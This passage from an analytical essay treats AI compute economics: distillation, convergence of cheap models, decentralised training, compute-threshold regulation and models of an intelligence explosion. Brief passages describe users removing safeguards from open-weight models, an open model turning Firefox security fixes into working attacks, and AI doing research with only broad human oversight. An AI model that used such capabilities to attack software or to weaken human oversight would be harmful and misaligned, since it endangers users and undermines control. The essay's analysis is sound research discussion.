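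Prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. Some of the decline came from competition, which can cut a company's profit without reducing the computation it needs. Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimated that better algorithms reduced prices about threefold a year.

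AISI also found large cost differences between suppliers. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. For routine office work, a Mozilla executive told Axios that cheaper models can be good enough at up to a fiftieth of the cost.

Low prices for using AI only partly support Moravec's view. A company can sell an answer for a fraction of a cent because its data centre serves many customers at once, so AI can become very cheap to use while the hardware it runs on stays very expensive. The gaming-card results are better evidence for his view because they concern hardware an ordinary person can buy.

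### Why the same ability needs less hardware

Better algorithms, compression and larger memories all help small machines do what once took large ones. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Compressing it to 4 bits per parameter reduces that to about 17 gigabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, up from 24 on the RTX 4090, which let the largest usable model grow by about 40%.

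The other main reason is distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the answers of a large "teacher". In the original method, the student also trains on the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token. If a sentence in a book continues with "dog", ordinary training shows the student only that "dog" came next. The teacher's probabilities may also show that "puppy" was nearly as likely and "carburettor" very unlikely, so each example carries more information. Companies that sell access to a model usually reveal only its text, but a student can still learn a great deal from that, especially if it includes worked reasoning.

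In January 2025, DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and trained it further on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. According to data Epoch AI collected, the resulting model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's version. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 60% four months earlier.

A group at Stanford and other institutions then got 60% from the same Alibaba model with only 1,000 examples, using reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training. But Alibaba had already trained the model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. The $14 covered teaching a capable model to reason at length, and both that model and the Google model had required large computers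 to train.

### Whether cheap systems can lead

If a small model has to learn from a stronger one, cheap systems can gain new abilities soon after they appear, but a stronger system must develop them first. DeepSeek tested this on a small scale by also training the Alibaba model directly, letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, without R1's examples. That version scored 55% on GPQA-Diamond, 7 points lower than the distilled one. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and larger training runs.

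Kimi K3's uneven results may have a similar explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced requests for attack code, so a model trained on Fable's output would have had few examples to learn from. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with such blocks switched off. The explanation fits the scores, but it rests on an unproven accusation, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into security skills. If it is right, a leading company can decide which abilities competitors can copy from its models, at least for a while.

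Followers also work with much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and Minimax combined. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest security skills of any open-weight model when it came out, according to CAISI. Even a follower that copies nothing can save a lot of computation, because the leader's success shows which goals are achievable. Nobody knows how much slower followers would be without a leader to learn from.

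New capabilities have appeared first on cheap hardware before. Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 ImageNet competition with two gaming cards, without copying a method from a larger machine. A student model can also overtake its teacher model where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, by attempting many problems and training on its own correct solutions. A cheap system could therefore reach human-level AI first. But its inventors would need to keep their method secret or develop it very quickly, since otherwise the owners of large machines could apply the same method with thousands of times more computing power. Since 2023, the most capable models in AISI's security tests have always been closed.

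### The argument that small budgets will catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders anyway, because extra computation brings diminishing returns as a model's loss nears its floor. If a follower trains with compute *c* and a leader with a larger amount *C*, a scaling law puts the difference between their losses at

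gap = *K*(*c*^(−*p*) − *C*^(−*p*))

where *K* is a constant and *p* is the exponent on compute. However much the leader spends, the second term can only shrink to zero. The gap therefore can't exceed *K**c*^(−*p*), which is the follower's own distance from the floor, and that distance shrinks as the follower's compute grows.

The speed of this convergence depends on how much more a fixed budget can do each year. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year for the same money and better methods cut the compute needed by a further factor of three, the effective compute a fixed budget buys grows 3.9-fold a year. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small models, the largest possible gap then halves every five and a half years. With the 0.154 that other researchers found, it halves in a little over three. If methods stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper, halving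 the gap would take 28 years at the lower exponent, so the argument relies far more on shared improvements in methods than on cheaper hardware.

Its weakest assumption is therefore that new methods are accessible. Leading companies publish less than they used to, and Gundlach's later experiments suggest that most of the gain from new methods since 2012 appears only in large training runs. If so, a developer with a small budget would get much less than the threefold saving.

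The three researchers also limit their result to models that learn to predict text from a fixed source. Developers now improve models by having them solve problems and learn from the results, and nobody has shown that this kind of training has a similar lower limit.

Even a small difference in loss may matter in practice. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that differences in loss reflect important differences in capability, but an employer or an attacker may care more about the whole task than about each step.

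The record so far is mixed. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between open and closed models rose slightly, from 7 to 8 points, when it should have shrunk. On LM Arena, small models gained 125 points a year and the best models gained 80, according to Epoch AI. Small models may have gained faster because people vote mostly on everyday questions, where a good answer is hard to improve on. People with small budgets may catch up first on such tasks and much later, or never, on the hardest ones.

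### Training on scattered machines

Cheap hardware could also lead if many owners pooled it. The obstacle is communication, since ordinary training requires every chip to exchange results after each step. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute, the computers will spend 94% of their time waiting for the transfer.

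In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. It trains its copy alone for a few hundred steps.
3. It calculates how far each parameter has moved from its starting value.
4. The sites average these movements and use the average to update the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds.
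5. Each site starts again from the updated model.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the share of time spent waiting in the example falls from 94% to 3%. Douillard and colleagues found that eight sites working this way trained a model about as good as one trained the ordinary way, although their models were small.

Two later projects used related methods over the internet. In November 2024 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens with partners on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOPs. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, in what its developers described in 2026 as the largest run of this kind. That comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, slightly more than BLOOM needed in 2022. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, about a thousand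 times as much.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest training runs. If both rates continued, decentralised projects would close a thousandfold gap in five years. But these projects started from almost nothing, and each increase requires many more participants with suitable machines.

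The machines that DiLoCo needs are not especially cheap, because each site must hold the whole model. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameters and the values used to update them. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 gigabytes, the combined memory of five RTX 5090s. Each site that trained INTELLECT-1 was a server with eight H100s. Dividing the model among smaller machines would solve the memory problem, but they would again have to exchange data during every step. Large companies can also use infrequent exchanges to connect their own data centres, so the method does not necessarily narrow their lead.

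### Wider access and higher peaks

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer gets more performance from the same budget. If better methods cut the compute needed for any given result tenfold, a developer who can afford 10^24 FLOPs can match a run that previously took 10^25, but a leader with 10^26 stays ahead because it can now do what would have taken 10^27.

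For this reason, Pilz, Heim and Brown expect large investors in compute to discover most new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before they spread. AISI describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Its figures suggest the delay lasts four to seven months. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards.

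Rules based on training compute work well at the start of this process, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and their data centres are too big to hide. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs, and a 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10^26. The table shows how the European threshold applies to five models, using estimates and index scores from Epoch AI.

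| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOPs) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

By these estimates, the three closed models are over the threshold and the two open ones are under it, although both open models score higher than GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The automatic rule would not apply to the open models, but European regulators can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

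Lowering the threshold would not help for long. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years to keep covering the same capability. It would then also cover BLOOM, which was worse than GPT-3 in English.

Export controls have a similar weakness. In October 2023 the United States extended its limits on chip sales to China to cover even the RTX 4090. The limits hamper Chinese companies that want to train a leading model or serve one to millions of people, but they do little to stop someone from downloading a finished model and running it on hardware already in the country. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips, according to The Decoder. If that is true, Kimi K3 is evidence that the controls don't fully work, and it does not show that a developer can do without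 the best chips.

Some proposals therefore focus on what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds that many of the security measures in EU rules are designed for developers who still control the model. It recommends testing for specific dangerous capabilities and investing in defensive AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of certain closed frontier models but apparently not of open ones.

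Defenders may have less time than the lag between models suggests. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in security skills, but it was good enough for these attacks, which depend on reading the published fix before users have installed it. Sending out updates faster would therefore protect people even if nobody could control who has the model.

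## Whether computing power limits an intelligence explosion

A six-month lead matters little while AI improves at a steady pace. It would matter much more if the first human-level system could do AI research, because its owner might make years' worth of progress before anyone else built a human-level system. Good described this loop, in which machines design better machines.

The self-improvement loop may need a different amount of computing power than the first human-level system. A company might need the world's largest machine to train such a system, then make it much more capable with better algorithms alone. Or a small laboratory might train one with little computing power, but have to wait years for enough chips to test the system's ideas.

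### Thinking faster on faster hardware

Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI even if nobody improved the software. If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, an AI moved to new hardware after that time will think twice as fast. A few more doublings would produce what he called "weak superintelligence", an intellect with roughly a human's abilities but much greater speed. After ten doublings, or fifteen years, the AI could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours.

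The argument works only if new hardware speeds up a single chain of thought. Much of the growth in computing power since 1998 has come from using more processors in parallel, which lets a company run more copies of a program without making each copy run faster. Bostrom recognised part of this change in a 2000 postscript, writing that the relevant measure was how much computing power a sum such as $100 million could buy, not the speed of individual processors.

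Running more copies of an AI researcher may speed up research less than making one copy think faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights have to come one after another, so adding more AI researchers does not produce them sooner. But a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in a few days. Moravec's comparison of research to a lottery suggests that adding copies would help, since more copies would have more chances of a lucky discovery. Nobody has tested either claim with large numbers of AI researchers.

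Faster chips would not particularly favour the owner of the largest machine, because anyone who could afford them would get the same speed-up. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* gives the example of an AI that costs $1 million in 2020, $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040. But the computing speed per dollar of leading AI supercomputers has recently grown only about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the fall from $1 million to $1,000 would take 26 years.

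### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common argument that cheap brain-scale hardware will bring human-level software within about two decades. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), says that better hardware improves AI, but often less than better software does. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that some discoveries cannot be hurried, and that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

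What happens after the first human-level system depends on whether hardware or software arrived last. If hardware arrived last, developers already know how to write the program and have been waiting for a machine that can run it. The first system will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, so only the owners of the largest machines will have one, and they will be able to run few copies. How quickly they can get more hardware will then limit progress.

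If software is the last requirement to be met, hardware will already have improved beyond what the program needs. This hardware overhang would let developers immediately run many copies of the program, or faster or larger versions. Salamon (2011) likewise noted that existing hardware might be able to run the first human-level program much faster than a human thinks. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that a singularity would probably be gradual if it came early and sudden if it came late.

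The size of the overhang depends on how much computing power each copy needs. At Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second, Colossus is fast enough to run two million copies, and one RTX 5090 gaming card is fast enough for about four, ignoring memory. At Bostrom's upper limit of 10^17, Colossus could run 2,000 copies, but the card couldn't run even one. With the lower figure, the overhang would extend to household computers, and anyone who obtained the program could run it.

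The case in which hardware arrives last is less clear-cut with modern training, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. A company with barely enough hardware to train a human-level system may have plenty to run it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips in about 57 days, and with the same number of operations the model could produce about 4.5 × 10^13 tokens. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, based on a test in which AI systems worked on research tasks for up to eight hours.

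By that measure, DeepSeek's modest cluster could do the daily work of about 1.6 million researchers. This assumes that a model of the same size could match a human researcher, and that the chips run it as efficiently as they train it, which they usually don't. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (range 2 million to 200 million) if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. So even if hardware had been the last obstacle to human-level AI, the owner of the training machine would probably have a large AI workforce from the first day.

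### What goes into AI research and what comes out

A workforce of millions would be much less useful if it had to wait for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a process with two inputs: the labour of researchers, *L*, and the compute available for experiments, *K*. The output is better algorithms, whose quality they call *A*:

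rate of increase in *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

*F* is the research effort that the two inputs produce together, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and *λ* describes how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows with *A*, creating a feedback loop.

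Whitfill and Wu combine labour and compute with a standard formula from economics:

*F* = [*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight given to compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes

*F* = 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*)

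If *K* and *L* both start at 1, so does *F*. Multiplying labour by 100 raises *F* to 200/101, or about 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If progress is proportional to effort (*λ* = 1), unlimited AI labour with fixed compute can at most double the rate of progress. With an elasticity above 1, this limit disappears.

| AI labour (compute fixed at 1) | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, elasticity 2 |
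|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

An elasticity below 1 always produces a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling is 16 times the original effort at an elasticity of 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9, so AI research could speed up enormously before a shortage of compute stopped the acceleration. At an elasticity of 2, the formula implies that researchers with no compute for experiments would still make a quarter of their original progress, which is hard to believe of modern AI. One elasticity is therefore unlikely to describe both small and enormous increases in labour.

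Whitfill and Wu define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in *A* while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity above 1, this happens if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1. With an elasticity below 1, it happens only if *φ* alone is greater than 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### What companies' spending suggests

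Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity, *σ*, from companies' past choices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. In their model, a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee by *σ*%. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated *σ* at 2.58. By this estimate, compute would not prevent an explosion.

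They then allowed for the possibility that researchers need to test ideas on models almost as large as the latest ones. In that case, the important input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train a leading model. Leading models have grown so quickly that each of these experiments has become more expensive relative to salaries, even though each operation has become cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

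Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments.

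The first estimate depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. One alternative method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, but the uncertainty range includes values below 1. These figures don't show whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

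### Whether experiments can get smaller

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks a software-driven explosion is possible, but in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* he calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to it. He and Daniel Eth argued in an earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that if such an explosion is possible, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. That argument does not settle whether research can accelerate without more experiments.

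Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, suggest several ways around the limit. AI systems doing research might learn to predict more from small experiments, find methods that need less compute, or make some discoveries without experiments at all. If they could learn as much from a model a thousandth of full size as people learn from one a hundredth of full size, they could run ten times as many experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments.

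More efficient software would reduce the compute needed for each experiment, but Whitfill and Wu point out that it would also reduce the compute needed for full training runs. If the company uses the freed compute to train more capable models, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. The transformer also supports the critics' case, since its advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

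If nothing else limits progress, it could accelerate very quickly. Chan and colleagues use *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*) to compare the gain from extra research labour with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If AI does all the research and *r* stays above 1, progress accelerates. They cite estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using average values, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress after 17 months would be more than ten times as fast as today.

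The forecast depends on leaving compute out. Progress slows from the start when the formula uses the same average values with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed compute. By the time software quality has doubled, its percentage growth rate has fallen to about three-quarters of the original. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain, and two of their three 90% ranges extend below 1. They come from years when compute was growing rapidly, which Chan and colleagues warn probably makes them too high for a world with fixed compute.

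In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put the chance that an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and at least ten years at about 20%. These figures come from a model whose inputs they chose themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that distinguishes between running more AI researchers and making them capable of work that only people could do before, but by design it leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

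### How long each round takes

Even with enough compute for experiments, each new model takes time to train. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one round of self-improvement the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can become infinite in a finite time, as a mathematical singularity requires, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation took three months and was ten times as good as the last, AI would be 10,000 times as good after a year, but its capability would remain finite however long the process continued.

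*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for its own model, in which any fixed delay in the feedback prevents a singularity. Progress can still accelerate enormously, which could be an intelligence explosion in the sense that matters to most people. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite capability.

Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, but larger machines can shorten this delay. A machine with twice as many chips could finish the same run in about half the time if the work divided cleanly between them. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, without a full run, but nobody knows how much this can improve a model.

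### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI has already made research productive enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their basic model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms)

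They put the first quantity at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, using Epoch AI's index to measure capability. The second must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must increase research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity increase at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model similar to Opus 4.8, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, while meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think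 even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in his February review, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. If algorithms improve only 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply, the threshold rises to about 23%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but that the gain from each point has been rising.

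They also suggest estimating that gain from company spending, by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, a range based on older data. Even with the higher factor, a company would need to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have been at most 1% six months earlier.

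Anthropic has published a more direct measure. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reported that AI did 26% of its research and development work largely autonomously in August 2026, with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The share of work AI does also doesn't show how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to cut the time the work takes by 80% to make research five times as fast.

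AI systems also remain uneven at research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

An acceleration could therefore begin in one kind of work and stop there. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code already uses half of a chip's capacity, so AI can make it at most twice as fast. They expect AI to improve most quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at work that depends on judgement or real-world experiments.

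### If software gains only the logarithm of hardware

In a general talk on the singularity, Vinge (2005) called it the most likely future short of a catastrophe, but he also considered how it might fail to happen if this slower kind of progress were the general rule. He imagined that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold increase in power adds the same fixed amount. If the maximum is 15 on a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second, it is 18 on one that performs 10^18, so hardware a thousand times as powerful raises the maximum by only 20%.

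In that world, owning the largest machine would bring little advantage, and the loop would probably die out because better hardware would hardly improve the AI that designs it. Vinge listed failing large software projects, demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's law, and software too weak to support radical hardware research as signs of such a world. Demand for AI chips in 2026 is strong, contrary to the second sign, but companies could be buying them in the mistaken belief that they will pay off.

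Epoch AI's index of test results rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, which is the relationship Vinge feared. But a point on the index has no fixed practical value. If each point makes an AI researcher several per cent more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, equal steps on the index produce exponential growth in research output. Vinge's scenario would require each point to be worth less than the last, but so far the gain to research from each point seems to be growing.

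### Whether owners of large machines would pull ahead

Once AI does the research, a company needs chips to run its researchers as well as its experiments. With equally good software, a company with ten times as many chips for research can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this produces ten times the research effort, whatever the elasticity. Large machines therefore matter even if compute is not a bottleneck. The elasticity determines whether a company with fewer chips can compensate with better software. If it is well below 1, better software soon stops helping because the company has too few chips for experiments.

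Chan and colleagues' 17-month scenario gives a rough idea of how much time extra compute saves. If twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast, the owner of Colossus 2, with 1.45 times the computing power of the next-largest site, could reach the same point in about 12 months, so it could start five months after its rival and still catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes a weaker effect, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. The extra compute would then make up for a late start of only about three months. A company could lose this advantage by using more of its machine to serve customers.

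A lead of a few months would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would amount to 40 months of ordinary progress. If a shortage of compute held progress to twice today's pace, the same lead would amount to eight months. Ord expects rapid self-improvement to widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Followers could narrow the gap by copying the leader's models, but they would have less to copy if the leader kept its best systems for internal research.

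A leader could also use its new capabilities to earn money for more hardware, continuing the cycle that has made company-owned machines grow quickly. This second loop favours companies that already own large machines, but it is slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build. The hardware loop also depends on public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
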